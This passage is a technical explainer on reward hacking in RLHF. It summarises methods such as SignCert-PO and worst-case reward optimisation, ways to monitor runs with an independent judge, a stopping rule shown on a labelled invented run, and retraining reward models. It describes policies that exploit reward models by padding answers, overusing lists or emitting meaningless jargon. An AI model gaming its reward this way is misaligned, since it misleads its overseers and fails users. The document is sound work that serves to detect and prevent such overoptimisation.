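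If a response has the hidden state h, its advantage A (its score minus the group average) is the product of the scalar head's weights and h − h̄, where h̄ is the group's average hidden state. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε can change the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that reverses its sign therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The SignCert-PO method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which shrinks a modest advantage more when the response is unusual, and can reverse it. Suppose two responses both score one point above average, but one is at a distance of 2 from the average hidden state and the other at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/10 = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its above-average score.

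The table gives win rates against human-written references, as judged by a gold reward model or, for the 3-billion-parameter models, by GPT-4.1 nano. The baseline is Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
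| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The gain is large where ordinary training failed, but only small where it already worked. For Pythia, the final SignCert-PO policy had a higher gold reward than the best checkpoint of the ordinary run, so the method did more than early stopping would have. It added no measurable time per step. It still needed a KL penalty, because at β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

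Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by gold win rate. A team without a gold model would have to use a judge instead. The formula also can't detect an error that comes with a large lead. If the reward model scores longer answers much higher, a padded answer gets a large advantage, and the formula leaves most of it in place.

### Train against the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a more pessimistic assumption. All they take as known about the true reward is its correlation c with the proxy on the reference policy's responses. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those responses, the worst-case reward is

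c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses.

Geometrically, m measures the part of the policy's departure from the reference policy that raises the proxy reward. The rest, of size √(χ² − m²), does not raise the proxy reward, and in the worst case it lowers the true reward.

Suppose m = 1 and χ² = 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the policy is sure to improve the true reward by at least 0.46. With a correlation of 0.4, it could lower the true reward by 0.52.

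This penalty grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses more common. In the heavy-tail example, the policy that raised the share of responses scoring above 100 from one in a million to 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100, so the objective would rule it out at any realistic correlation.

The evidence for language models is thin. Only one of the five test environments was RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The method had a better worst-case reward than both an ensemble and an earlier method with a similar penalty, but it optimises worst-case reward, so the comparison favours it. The correlation is also unknown in practice, and the paper offers no principled way to choose it.

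A bounded reward is the easiest of these alternatives to add to PPO, and SignCert-PO has the best evidence for methods without a critic. With either one, a team still needs to know when the policy has stopped improving.

### What to watch during a run

**An independent judge.** The judge that evaluates the policy should have different pretraining from the reward model and should not be trained on the same comparisons. If labellers slightly preferred lists, a judge trained on their choices will probably favour lists too and overrate a policy that writes almost nothing but lists. The ensemble policies of Eisenstein and colleagues appeared more stable when scored by such a judge than by an outside one. Fu and colleagues had their judges compare every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response shown first. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 pairs. They preferred the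 policy's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%, although each agreed with the judge on only about 75% of pairs.

**The gap between proxy and judge.** Averaging σ(r − r_ref) converts reward scores into a predicted win rate, which can be compared with the judge's. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the two matched closely until the predicted win rate reached about 0.8, a typical lead of 1.4 points. Above that, the reward model predicted the judge's win rate poorly. Another check is how often the reward model and the judge prefer the same one of two responses from the policy. With ordinary training, Ono and colleagues saw this agreement fall towards 50% as the policy moved away from the reference policy.

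**Length and format.** Average length, the share of answers that contain lists and the amount of copied text take almost no effort to measure. They should be measured on the same prompts at every check, since changing the prompts can also change all three.

People should read samples of the policy's responses, because averages don't show what it has learned to do. Fu and colleagues found one policy that answered a request for presentation slides with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, described beaches at length and gave no comparison. The samples should include some random responses and some on which the reward model and the judge disagree most.

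These measurements also distinguish overoptimisation from instability. The remedy for overoptimisation is to stop training or renew the reward model. But if the proxy reward and the judge's win rate fall together, as they did when the 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy collapsed, the optimiser has failed, and a lower learning rate or a bounded reward is more likely to help.

### A stopping rule

The following rule uses 1,000 held-out prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 2 points. The thresholds are a reasonable starting point but have not been tested.

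1. Every 200 steps, save the policy and have the judge compare its responses with the reference policy's.
2. Read 50 samples if answers have grown by more than 15% since the last check while the win rate has risen by less than two points.
3. Stop when the win rate is at least four points below its best at two checks in a row, or when readers find that the policy is exploiting the reward model.
4. Return to the earliest checkpoint whose win rate is within two points of the best.

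An invented run shows how it works.

| Step | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate predicted by reward model | Judge's win rate | Average length (tokens) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 210 | Start |
| 200 | 3 | 61% | 59% | 215 | Continue |
| 400 | 8 | 70% | 65% | 225 | Continue |
| 600 | 15 | 78% | 68% | 240 | Continue |
| 800 | 24 | 85% | 69% | 285 | Read samples: some padding, continue |
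| 1,000 | 35 | 91% | 64% | 340 | First large drop: read samples again |
| 1,200 | 48 | 95% | 60% | 400 | Second large drop: stop |

The team returns to step 600 because step 800's win rate is only one point higher, which is within the noise, and its answers are 19% longer. The reward model's predicted win rate rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop. The gap between the predicted and measured win rates widens from the start, while the policy is still improving, so a team that stopped as soon as a gap appeared would lose most of the gain.

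The six checks after the start take 12,000 judgements, because the judge compares each pair in both orders. The chosen checkpoint's win rate is slightly too high, since a checkpoint with a lucky result is more likely to be chosen, so the team should measure it again on new prompts. A KL budget estimated from best-of-n samples can help the team decide when to check more often, but they should use the judge's results to decide when to stop.

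### Collect new comparisons and retrain

Stopping the run keeps the best policy that the current reward model can produce. Improving the policy further requires training the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy now writes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that a reward model can lose calibration at high rewards because it was trained on the initial model's outputs, few of which deserved high scores.

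*RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes the standard loop. In each round, the team samples prompts, draws two responses to each from current policies, collects a preference and adds the pair to the dataset. The team then trains on all the data collected so far. The two responses can come from different versions of the policy, so that the comparisons cover a wider range of text.

Anthropic used this approach for an early assistant with 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained on the original, static dataset. The comparison was not quite fair, because the newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. *RLHF Workflow* reports that Meta's Llama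 2 (2023) also improved through repeated rounds, and notes that neither project published all its data and training details.

New labels are the main cost. At two minutes per comparison, 5,000 pairs take about 170 hours of labelling, before any training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid that cost by reusing the old comparisons. They multiply the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair of responses a and b by

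w = π(a|x) π(b|x) / (π_ref(a|x) π_ref(b|x))

A pair of responses gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the reference policy to write them. If the policy has become four times as likely to write response a and half as likely to write response b, the weight is 4 × ½ = 2. This helps when the reward model can't fit all the comparisons at once, because it prioritises accuracy on the text that the policy now produces. Ackermann and colleagues show that without such a correction, even unlimited comparisons from the reference policy may not lead to the best policy.

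One study retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples of policy training and then measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. On Reddit summaries, two rounds of retraining raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.9% to 73.6%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on short chatbot answers were only about three points.

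The reweighting itself may account for little of this. The raw weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. In a test with a single run per method, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, with no new reward model, raised it to 67.5%. Adding one retrained reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to 71.7%.

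The method needs no new labels or samples, but each round requires retraining the reward model and restarting PPO's value function from scratch. Retraining more often gave worse results, probably because the new value function was inaccurate at first. The team also needs the original policy's probability for each response, which rules out most borrowed datasets. Reweighting also can't make up for information missing from the labelled data, so it won't help with the policy's new padding if no labelled response resembles it.

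*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. Its method, DIAL, keeps adapting the reward model to them during PPO, and the paper reports faster training and better results on a separate safety test. Generating labels automatically is riskier. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, a method that retrained the reward model on synthetic labels did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots.

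Human labels are therefore most useful on the responses that triggered the stopping rule. In the invented run, the team would sample pairs from step 600, where the next round begins, and from steps 1,000 and 1,200, where the reward model and the judge disagreed most. Some pairs should compare a padded answer with a concise one that has the same content, so that the labels measure how padding alone affects human preferences. The old comparisons should stay in the training set, because a reward model trained only on recent responses may no longer detect the faults that earlier rounds removed.
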